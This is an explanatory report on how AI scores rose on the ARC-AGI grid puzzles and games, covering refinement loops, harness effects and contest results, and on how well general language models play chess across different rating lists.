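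Extra reasoning does help on harder puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh cite the foundation's tests of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The model scored 22.8% at its low reasoning setting and 42.4% at its highest, with the same weights and therefore the same training data.

**Refinement loops** make proposing and checking explicit. Software around the model prompts it for a candidate rule, tests the rule on the examples, reports the mistakes and prompts it for a better version. ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the year of the refinement loop and described two versions. Jeremy Berman's system improved rules written in plain English, while Eric Pang's improved Python programs and stored useful pieces of code for later puzzles.

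The best-known example came from the start-up Poetiq. Its harness has the model write code, runs the code, fixes errors and combines several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. With this harness, Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Google's own system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, so Poetiq beat it at less than half the price. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5.

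### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles within the limits on computing time. On 4 December the foundation announced that four teams had passed that target (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Faisal's article and EconoTimes' shorter *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) give Chen's score but not the method, although all the winning solutions are open source.

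Papers by two other entrants describe how strong systems for this contest worked. In the system Frieder describes, several agents (copies of a model that can run code) work on a puzzle separately. Each writes and tests programs that turn the input grids into the outputs. A refiner then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate answers. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was too large for the contest hardware, so the system removes parts of it and stores the remaining weights with less precision. One of the selected submissions also used weights trained further with reinforcement learning. The system is therefore a refinement loop around a reasoning model, heavily engineered to finish within twelve hours.

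Nguyen and Trinh used the same open base model as Frieder, also with a tool for checking programs. They scored 56.67% on the semi-private puzzles, while Frieder's best submission scored 87.22%. The 30-point gap shows how much the surrounding software and tuning matter. With the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, Nguyen and Trinh raised their score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by managing the model's limited time better. For example, they gave every test grid a long first attempt before trying any grid a second time.

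In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles, but that achieving it cheaply still required new scientific ideas. They were right about accuracy, but the contest result suggests they were too pessimistic about cost, since four teams passed 85% within tight limits on computing time.

### How much data does a solver need?

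If data coverage were the main obstacle, a system that had seen almost no data should fail. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, comes close to testing this. Its network has 76,000 weights, about one fifty-thousandth as many as NVARC's model. For each puzzle, the network starts with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, without any text, for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card before answering.

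CompressARC solves a puzzle by compressing it. A message describing the puzzle could list the colour of every cell, but it would be shorter to give a rule that produces the output grids, plus corrections for any cells the rule gets wrong. The shortest message is likely to contain the true rule, because a rule that explains all the examples needs no corrections. CompressARC treats its network as the rule. Training reduces both the information needed to describe the network and its errors on the known grids, and the network's output for the missing grid is the answer. Liao showed that minimising an ordinary training loss can replace the enormous search over possible programs that this approach would otherwise need.

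CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The first score matches that of the 2020 contest winner, though on different puzzles, and exceeds the 5% scored by GPT-4o, which was trained on a large part of the internet. Training on a large amount of general text is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a modest score. But CompressARC does start with some knowledge, because its designers built in the assumption that a rule remains the same kind of rule when the grid is rotated or the colours are swapped. Other systems learn this from examples.

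Systems that train only on ARC puzzles do better. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trained for an hour and a half on only the public puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2, about as many as the Tiny Recursive Model, another small network without pretraining. Faisal reports that by 2026 a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, more than Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored a year earlier.

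These results limit how much data coverage can explain. Between 20% and 45% of the puzzles in the first set can be solved without general pretraining. The rest may need it, since the systems known to score above 85% on either set all build on large pretrained models. Some data about the puzzles themselves was always available, because anyone could download the 400 public training puzzles from 2019 onwards.

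### Was o3 good at reasoning or good at ARC?

The o3 preview's result in December 2024 is the most famous jump in ARC scores and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was targeted training, but Chollet had published the puzzles for that purpose. The preview also used a very large amount of computation. In the run that scored 75.7%, it made six attempts at each puzzle and combined them, and in the run that scored 87.5%, it made 1,024.

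Models not known to have been tailored to ARC scored much lower at around the same time. In the foundation's tests, o1-preview scored 18% in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from China, scored 15.8% in January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had scored 14%. R1 had learned largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but that alone gave it almost no advantage over an ordinary chatbot on ARC. The arrival of the first reasoning models therefore doesn't explain the jump to 75.7%.

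The released version of o3 is a better comparison. When it came out in April 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it had not been trained on ARC data, not even the public training puzzles. It was also a different model from the preview, using less computation per answer and tuned more for everyday use. In an analysis dated 22 April, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that it scored 53% on the first set at medium effort.

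Going by OpenAI's statement, the rise from 18% for o1-preview to 53% for the released o3 happened without training aimed at ARC. That rise is the best evidence in this case for general reasoning ability. The 23-point gap between the released o3 and the o3 preview's lower-compute run could come from the ARC training, the additional computation or other differences between the models. Nobody has published results for a version of the preview without the ARC training, which would show how much that training contributed.

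The released o3 also scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format and kind of answer key as the original ARC puzzles. Whatever it had learned from mathematics and code carried over to easy grid puzzles but not yet to harder ones.

Base models were still doing poorly on the first set in March 2026, although it had been public for more than six years and had probably entered a good deal of training data. The best reasoning models solved nearly all of it within a few months of that date. So even with plenty of data about the benchmark, a model seems to need some way of working on a puzzle before it answers.

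### Did attention come before the jumps?

The 2020 ARC contest attracted 913 teams with a prize fund of only $20,000, and two further contests in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each, but the leading AI companies published hardly any scores. That changed after June 2024, when Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize with more than $1 million. The best private score rose from 33% before the contest to above 50% five months later, and six months after the launch OpenAI announced the o3 result.

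The order of events fits the idea that developer attention led to the gains, but some of the details don't. The 2024 contest attracted 1,430 teams, only about 50% more than in 2020, yet the leading entries scored more than twice as high. The later entrants could fine-tune open language models, which the earlier ones didn't have. Reasoning models also arrived during the same months, so timing alone can't separate their effect from the prize's. The contest entries help separate the two, because test-time training needed no reasoning model. Two different methods brought large gains within half a year of the prize, which is easier to explain if attention played a part.

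Companies can also start paying attention to a benchmark after a model does well on it. Four leading AI companies put ARC scores in their model cards (technical descriptions of their models) in 2025, after o3's high score had made news. Those reports came too late to have caused the 2024 jump, but they show that the companies were watching the benchmark before scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 92.5% for models without a special harness.

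Comparing the two sets of puzzles supports the same conclusion. AI scores took five years to reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1 but less than fifteen months to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-2, although people need about ten times as long to solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The answer keys work the same way in both sets, but by the time ARC-AGI-2 appeared, reasoning models and test-time training already existed, ARC had a large prize, and developers knew the format.

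The 2025 and 2026 contests used the same benchmark, computing limits and target, but the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25%. The number of teams grew from 1,455 to 8,466, though the 2026 figure includes a separate contest on ARC-AGI-3. Entrants also had much better models to start from. Given unlimited time, Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, could solve 42.4% of the semi-private puzzles before any contestant had worked on the model. The 2025 winner had needed millions of ARC-like training samples to reach 24%.

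## Why did ARC-AGI-3 scores rise from under 1% to near 100% in six months?

AI models took years to score well on the ARC grid puzzles, but less than six months to do so on the games of ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games on 25 March 2026, every commercial model it tested scored below 1%. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Developers had released much stronger models in the meantime, and testers had begun to let models keep their earlier reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% when it could not keep that reasoning.

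### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Games use some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. In the public game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner, but a new player sees only coloured cells that change with each key press.

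Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. As with the grids, the designers relied only on core knowledge. Here that includes simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

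The designers also tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the other games in the set. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's technical paper, describes a test for similarity between two games. Someone writes one program that solves both and compares its length with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the joint program is at least 50% shorter, the games are probably too similar. For example, two games with 200-line solutions would fail the test if one 200-line program could solve both.

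The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 back. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and runs its contest on the other 55, which are fully private. The published games are deliberately easier and share few mechanics with the hidden ones, so scores on different sets can't be compared directly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness.

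ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, meaning that people can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public games.

### How the scoring works

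The score is called relative human action efficiency (RHAE). For each completed level, it compares the player's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, which is roughly the median among the testers who completed that level:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A level the player doesn't complete scores zero. A cap slightly above the human baseline limits the credit for unusually fast solutions. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much.

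Suppose that the human baseline is 10 actions on each of the first three levels of a six-level game. A model completes them in 10, 20 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. The six weights add up to 21, so its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) / 21 ≈ 8%

The model has completed three of the six levels but scores only 8%. Even if it had matched human speed on all three, it would have scored 29%. In official tests, an attempt also ends once a model has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

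A model can therefore complete some levels and still score near zero. In a game with six levels, completing only the first at human speed earns about 4.8% of the credit. A model that did this in six of the 55 semi-private games and failed at everything else would score about 0.5%, the best score at launch.

### Scores from March to November 2026

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features of the developer's service to keep the model's hidden reasoning and to summarise long histories. All scores below are for the semi-private games.

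| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

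The scores in the last three rows come from ARC Prize's results list and Faisal's report on the December announcement. The list doesn't show which harness produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter, because the score is so far above the model's Standard result.

The biggest gains came late and close together. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about five times as much as Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 roughly quadrupled that score about two weeks later. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize. The Decoder reported at the time that this brought the total to six out of 25.

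Many other models released that autumn still did badly. On ARC Prize's list, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Yet Inkling 2 Small had solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 grids, and GPT-5.6, which scored 7.8% on the games, had solved 92.5%. Skill at inferring a rule from finished examples was not enough to play well. The games also require a player to guess the goal and to choose which examples to create through its actions.

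### From wrong theories to working models of a game

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize then examined 160 recordings of their play on the public games, as described in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, coding agents compared the models' reasoning with it, and people checked the findings.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out how to use it in the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key dip the container in paint. It never worked out that it needed to copy the pattern by turning the container the right way and then dipping it.

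Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, and wasted actions testing that idea.

Some early successes were partly luck. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on the targets to try to fill them and never recovered.

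The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In a game based on mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

The Standard harness may explain part of GPT-5.5's indecision. OpenAI later found that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. If the harness did the same to GPT-5.5, that model would have had trouble sticking to any theory. But lost reasoning is a poor explanation for Opus's mistake in ka59, where the model stuck with a false theory for too long.

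ARC Prize found that Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand of its own, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next. One plan, an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms, began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Other notes recorded the coordinates of each control or the player's position and direction on a given turn. In these notes, Astra turned separate observations into rules for choosing its next move, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in cd82.

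The foundation had expected even an AI system able to finish the games to need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation now describes the best models' performance as close to all or nothing. Once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

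Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

### What happens to a model's reasoning between moves

In the Standard harness, a model receives a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model's visible replies stay in the conversation, but the harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the model's hidden chain of thought. That harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. Games can last much longer than that, and one of Astra's notes comes from a game's 708th frame.

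In an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed only how the harness handled the model's earlier reasoning and messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages nearly tripled the model's score on the public games, to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. Because the model still had its earlier conclusions, it needed less reasoning for each move and followed a consistent strategy for longer.

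OpenAI's 38.3% is for the easier public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is for the semi-private ones, so comparing them doesn't show which model is better. Some press reports, including The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, made that comparison and concluded that OpenAI's model was ahead. Reports made a similar mistake after Astra's release. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely shared reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it.

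Astra's results avoid both problems because the foundation ran the same model on the same games with both harnesses. It also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
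| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference in the Standard harness, perhaps because more thinking at each turn can make up for what the model has lost from earlier turns. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort. This may be because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, scores depend less on how much a model thinks than on how much of that thinking is still available on the next move.

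### Did Opus 5 really reach 99.95%?

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger harness effect. Strands Agents is an open-source kit for building AI agents. Its developers wrote that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the same minimal harness their users run every day. They presented this as a rise from 30.16%.

The high score is for the public games, since the post mentions 734 scripts that the agent wrote "across 25 games", the size of the public set. The 30.16% comes from the 55 semi-private games, so the rise reflects both the harness and easier games. The harness also went beyond common tools for running commands and searching files. The developers added a program that saved every board to a log, gave the model instructions for formatting its moves and carried them out.

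Opus 5 also came out four months after the public games, so material about them could have entered its training data. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* gives a similar warning about its own result on the public games, saying the result shows saturation of that set only.

The same caution applies to other high scores achieved with harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness called Schema, which has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Any game that scored below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or more reasoning, and the better result counted. This raises the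 average, and a person playing a game for the first time doesn't get a second run. NVIDIA reported a score of 100% for Opus 5 in NVIDIA's agent system, against a baseline of 30%.

Good results on known games may not carry over to new ones. At the foundation's request, researchers built harnesses for three public games and tested them on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Evidently the model could read the grids and enter moves well enough to win when the harness suited the game, but a harness that worked for one game could be useless for another.

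### The dispute over a fair test

When the foundation launched the benchmark, it said its official scores would not use a harness, in the sense of extra software built to help the model. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who had prepared it for these games. A common interface would also make models from different companies comparable. The foundation expected companies to build useful general ideas into their commercial models anyway, as they had done with chain-of-thought reasoning.

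OpenAI objected that the official harness was not neutral. It trains its models to solve long tasks with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them the same way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Deleting this reasoning would test the models under conditions that differ from both their training and their ordinary use. The foundation may also have treated the companies unequally by using an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

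In reply, Chollet distinguished harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He accepted general settings, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report them and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores, one to compare models under identical conditions and the other to show how well each model does with the tools its developer designed for it.

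The human baseline partly supports OpenAI's argument. The testers had no notepad and no way to run code, but they could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning therefore makes the comparison with people fairer, but letting it write and run programs does not.

The foundation still has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. Nobody outside the company can read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, and the choice of harness can change which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7% with the adapter, but Fable 5.2 led by 81.2% to 70.3% in the Standard harness. Fable 5.2 seems better at deciding what to write down, a useful skill for an agent that has to work from its own notes.

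### What contestants achieved with open models

Entrants in the 2026 contest could build any harness they liked, but they couldn't use Astra or Opus because the contest, like the grid contest, banned internet access.

Specialised systems were once ahead of general models. The research group Tufa Labs won a preview contest in summer 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. Its entry was a small image-processing network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen, then tried those first. This was efficient trial and error, with no attempt to understand the games.

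By June 2026, Tufa Labs had switched to a language model. Its new entry, The Duck, won the contest's first interim prize using Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model that played by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and credited the gains to better base models and to showing the model images of the board. The third-placed entry included a complicated system for choosing between possible moves, but its best run had that system switched off.

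Tufa Labs also won the final contest, with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking, after nine hours on a single graphics processor. Its agents test their ideas about a game with short sequences of actions. They record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files that remain available when the conversation becomes too long. The entry does not update its weights on the test games, although one of the selected submissions switches after six hours to weights already trained further with reinforcement learning.

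These results suggest that a well-designed system can achieve a lot with a modest model, even on hidden games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast and relatively small model, scored only 5.8% in ARC Prize's own October tests. But the contest used different games and let entrants prepare specifically for the benchmark, so the gap doesn't reflect the harness alone.

### How much of the rise came from the harness?

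Between March and September, the best score in the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7%. Switching Astra to the adapter then added 37.2 points. By this count, better models account for just over three-fifths of the total rise and the harness for the rest. By November the models' share was larger, because Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% without the adapter.

The foundation also changed the Standard harness slightly around the time of Opus 4.8's test, rewriting the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%, so the new prompt alone can't explain much of the rise, though later models may have made better use of it.

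A more serious problem with the three-fifths figure is that it depends on the order of the changes. If testers had switched to the adapter in March, the harness might have added little, because the models of the time had few correct ideas to keep. An early experiment suggests this. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* reports that in May the foundation gave an agent memory and tools for running code, and it scored 5.2% on the easier public games. Two months later, Schema nearly solved the same games with models that did badly in the Standard harness. The quality of the harness clearly mattered too, but Schema's designers could study the games first, and no one has published Schema's score on the hidden games.

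The harness and the model therefore increased each other's effect. Saved reasoning is useful only if the model has understood something, and a model that understands a game will still play badly if it loses its conclusions after each move. The harness explains most of the last third of the rise, from 62.7% to 99.9%. It doesn't explain why Astra did so much better than Opus 4.6 when both had to rely on their own notes. That difference came from the models themselves, whether through better general reasoning or training on similar games.

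## How well do general language models play chess, and why?

The best general language models of late 2026 play chess about as well as a strong club player. Two years earlier, most chatbots could hardly get through a game without breaking the rules. Chess engines are still far stronger than any general language model.

Chess helps separate the effect of data on AI progress from the effect of developer attention. Millions of games are online, and an engine can judge a move quickly and cheaply. But AI companies had little reason to train chatbots to play, because anyone who wants a strong opponent can download a free engine. If plenty of public data were enough for progress, language models should have become good at chess long before they became good at ARC puzzles.

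But a public archive helps a model only if the developer includes it in the training data. Some of the disagreement about why models play badly is about how much chess their training data contained.

### What a small chess network can do

Chatbots run on transformers, a type of neural network that also works well for chess. Google DeepMind trained a chess transformer with only 270 million weights. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes its training data as 15 billion pairs of a position and a move, each scored by the engine Stockfish. The network estimates the chance of winning after a given move, so it can play by comparing its estimates for all the legal moves. Unlike an ordinary engine, it doesn't look ahead, but it still reached a rating of 2299 and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles.

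*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that a network from the Leela Chess Zero project, with 240 million weights, plays at a near-superhuman level without search. So a transformer can learn to play chess very well without being large. But this kind of network only plays chess, while a general model has to learn the game from training data that also covers many other subjects.

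### How Elo ratings work

An Elo rating predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If player A has rating *A* and player B has rating *B*, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. The difference is 130 points, so Gemini's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.325)), or about 0.68. In 100 games between the two, Gemini should score about 68 points.

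Testers rate a new model by having it play opponents with known ratings, then finding the rating at which the formula predicts the model's actual score. A model that scores 90% against an engine rated 750 gets a rating of about 1130. A model that loses every game has no finite rating, because the formula predicts a score above zero for any finite rating.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would leave its predictions unchanged. Ratings from different tests therefore can't be compared unless the tests use the same reference players.

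### The 2023 model that outplayed its successors

The rating list *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* covers models from 2022 to November 2026 on a single scale. The scale's reference points are engines with known ratings on Lichess, a free chess server. The models receive the current position on every turn, and a second illegal move loses the game. A program that picks legal moves at random has a fixed rating of 400.

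| Released | Model | Rating | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −500 | 299 | 47.8% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |
| September 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| November 2024 | GPT-4o | −53 | 211 | 83.5% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 148 | 83 | 92.9% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1334 | 27 | 99.2% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 345 | 48 | 92.8% |
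| November 2025 | GPT-5.1, high effort | 1430 | 39 | 99.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 1963 | 51 | 99.7% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2178 | 18 | 99.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, high effort | 378 | 38 | 97.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 1587 | 23 | 98.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
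| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released for continuing text rather than chatting, plays about as well as Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players and has a rating of 1628. No later model on the list overtook it until Gemini 3 Pro, released 26 months later. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rate below the random player, which never breaks the rules. They tried an illegal move on more than one turn in ten and forfeited many games as a result, so their low ratings don't necessarily mean that their moves are worse than random ones.

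One explanation is that the model relied on memorised patterns, as Liu, He and colleagues (2025) say in *ChessArena*, citing an analysis by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. But it can't have relied only on memorised games. Chess has an estimated 10^47 positions, and most games soon reach one that nobody has recorded, yet 99.6% of the model's first attempts at a move were legal.

Another explanation is training data. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Somebody therefore selected good games, which fits Karpathy's account of how OpenAI's models improved at chess. But GPT-4 itself has a rating of only 6 as a chatbot, so having the data was not enough to make it play well.

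The format of the conversation probably accounts for much of the gap. A model that continues text can add the next move to an unfinished game record. A chat model has to answer a request in a conversation, a format quite different from the game records in its training data. The blogger Dynomight tested this idea in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024). GPT-4o played much better when the prompt told it to write out the whole game so far before adding its move, so its play in an ordinary chat evidently understated its ability.

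Results on single positions also suggest hidden knowledge. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles, compared with 22.9% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo and 7.2% for Claude 3 Opus. But 12.7% of GPT-4o's answers were illegal moves, and a model with that error rate will rarely get through a whole game.

### Four tests on four scales

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models. On each turn a model could retrieve the board, retrieve a list of legal moves or make a move, but it had no record of earlier moves. Each model first played 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of these games on average, and the other models won 0.7%.

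The models without reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow instructions, for example by giving three invalid answers in a row. Even those that followed the instructions rarely won. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, and its average game ran almost to the limit of 200 turns, so it could keep making legal moves but not deliver checkmate. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at medium effort.

The strongest models then played the engine Dragon 1, whose adjustable levels are matched to chess.com ratings. At low effort, o3 reached a rating of 758, slightly above the average player on the site. In September 2025, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

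Liu and colleagues ran over 800 games among 13 models for *ChessArena*. Most models received a list of legal moves because they couldn't play effectively without one. None beat Maia-1100, and some finished below a random player because they gave unusable answers. Nearly all did badly when they had to move without writing out their reasoning. When Liu and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2026, they still wrote in the abstract that no model beats Maia-1100. This was out of date by then, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 550 points above Maia-1100 on the Lichess list.

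Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, launched its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament between chatbots. The models received only text and had no tools. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that the organisers estimated the strength of o3, the winner, at 1686 on a human scale and that of Grok 4, the runner-up, at 1395.

Both models played poorly in the final. McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, notes that the openings often made sense, presumably because the models had seen them in training, but that serious errors came later. In the game whose moves McShane gives, o3 lost its queen on move 12. Four moves later, Grok 4 lost its queen after moving it to a square where a knight could attack it and the king at once. McShane called the standard of play "woeful" but still thought it a huge step forward from a couple of years before.

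A ranking called ChessBench gave much lower ratings in July 2026. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the ranking signed "Claude.ai", lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 1149 and GPT-5.5 second with 1119. According to the summary, these ratings indicate novice strength, but the scale may not match that of FIDE, the international chess federation.

| Test | What the scale is based on | Highest-rated general model | Rating |
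|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Chess*, 2025 | Engine levels matched to chess.com | o3, low effort | 758 |
| Game Arena, August 2025 | Estimated human rating | o3 | 1686 |
| ChessBench, July 2026 | Its own scale | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | Leela networks matched to Lichess | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Lichess Classical list, to November 2026 | Engines rated on Lichess | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 |

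The ratings in the last column come from different tests, so their decline between August 2025 and July 2026 doesn't mean that models got worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro has two ratings in the table that are more than 1,000 points apart. Even two scales based on Lichess can give very different ratings. GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort is rated 1822 by Bhaskar and colleagues and 735 on the Lichess Classical list. The tests differ in their opponents, prompts and rules about illegal moves, and some models seem much more sensitive to these differences than others.

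### Has chess had its sudden rise?

General language models have improved at chess to the level of good amateurs, but they haven't mastered it. On the Lichess Classical list, the ratings of Google's Pro models rose from 345 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 1963 (Gemini 3 Pro) in five months. DeepSeek's V4 Flash rose from 920 to 1584 between its April and July 2026 versions, and OpenAI's models rose from 378 (GPT-5.5) to 1996 (GPT-6 Astra) between April and September.

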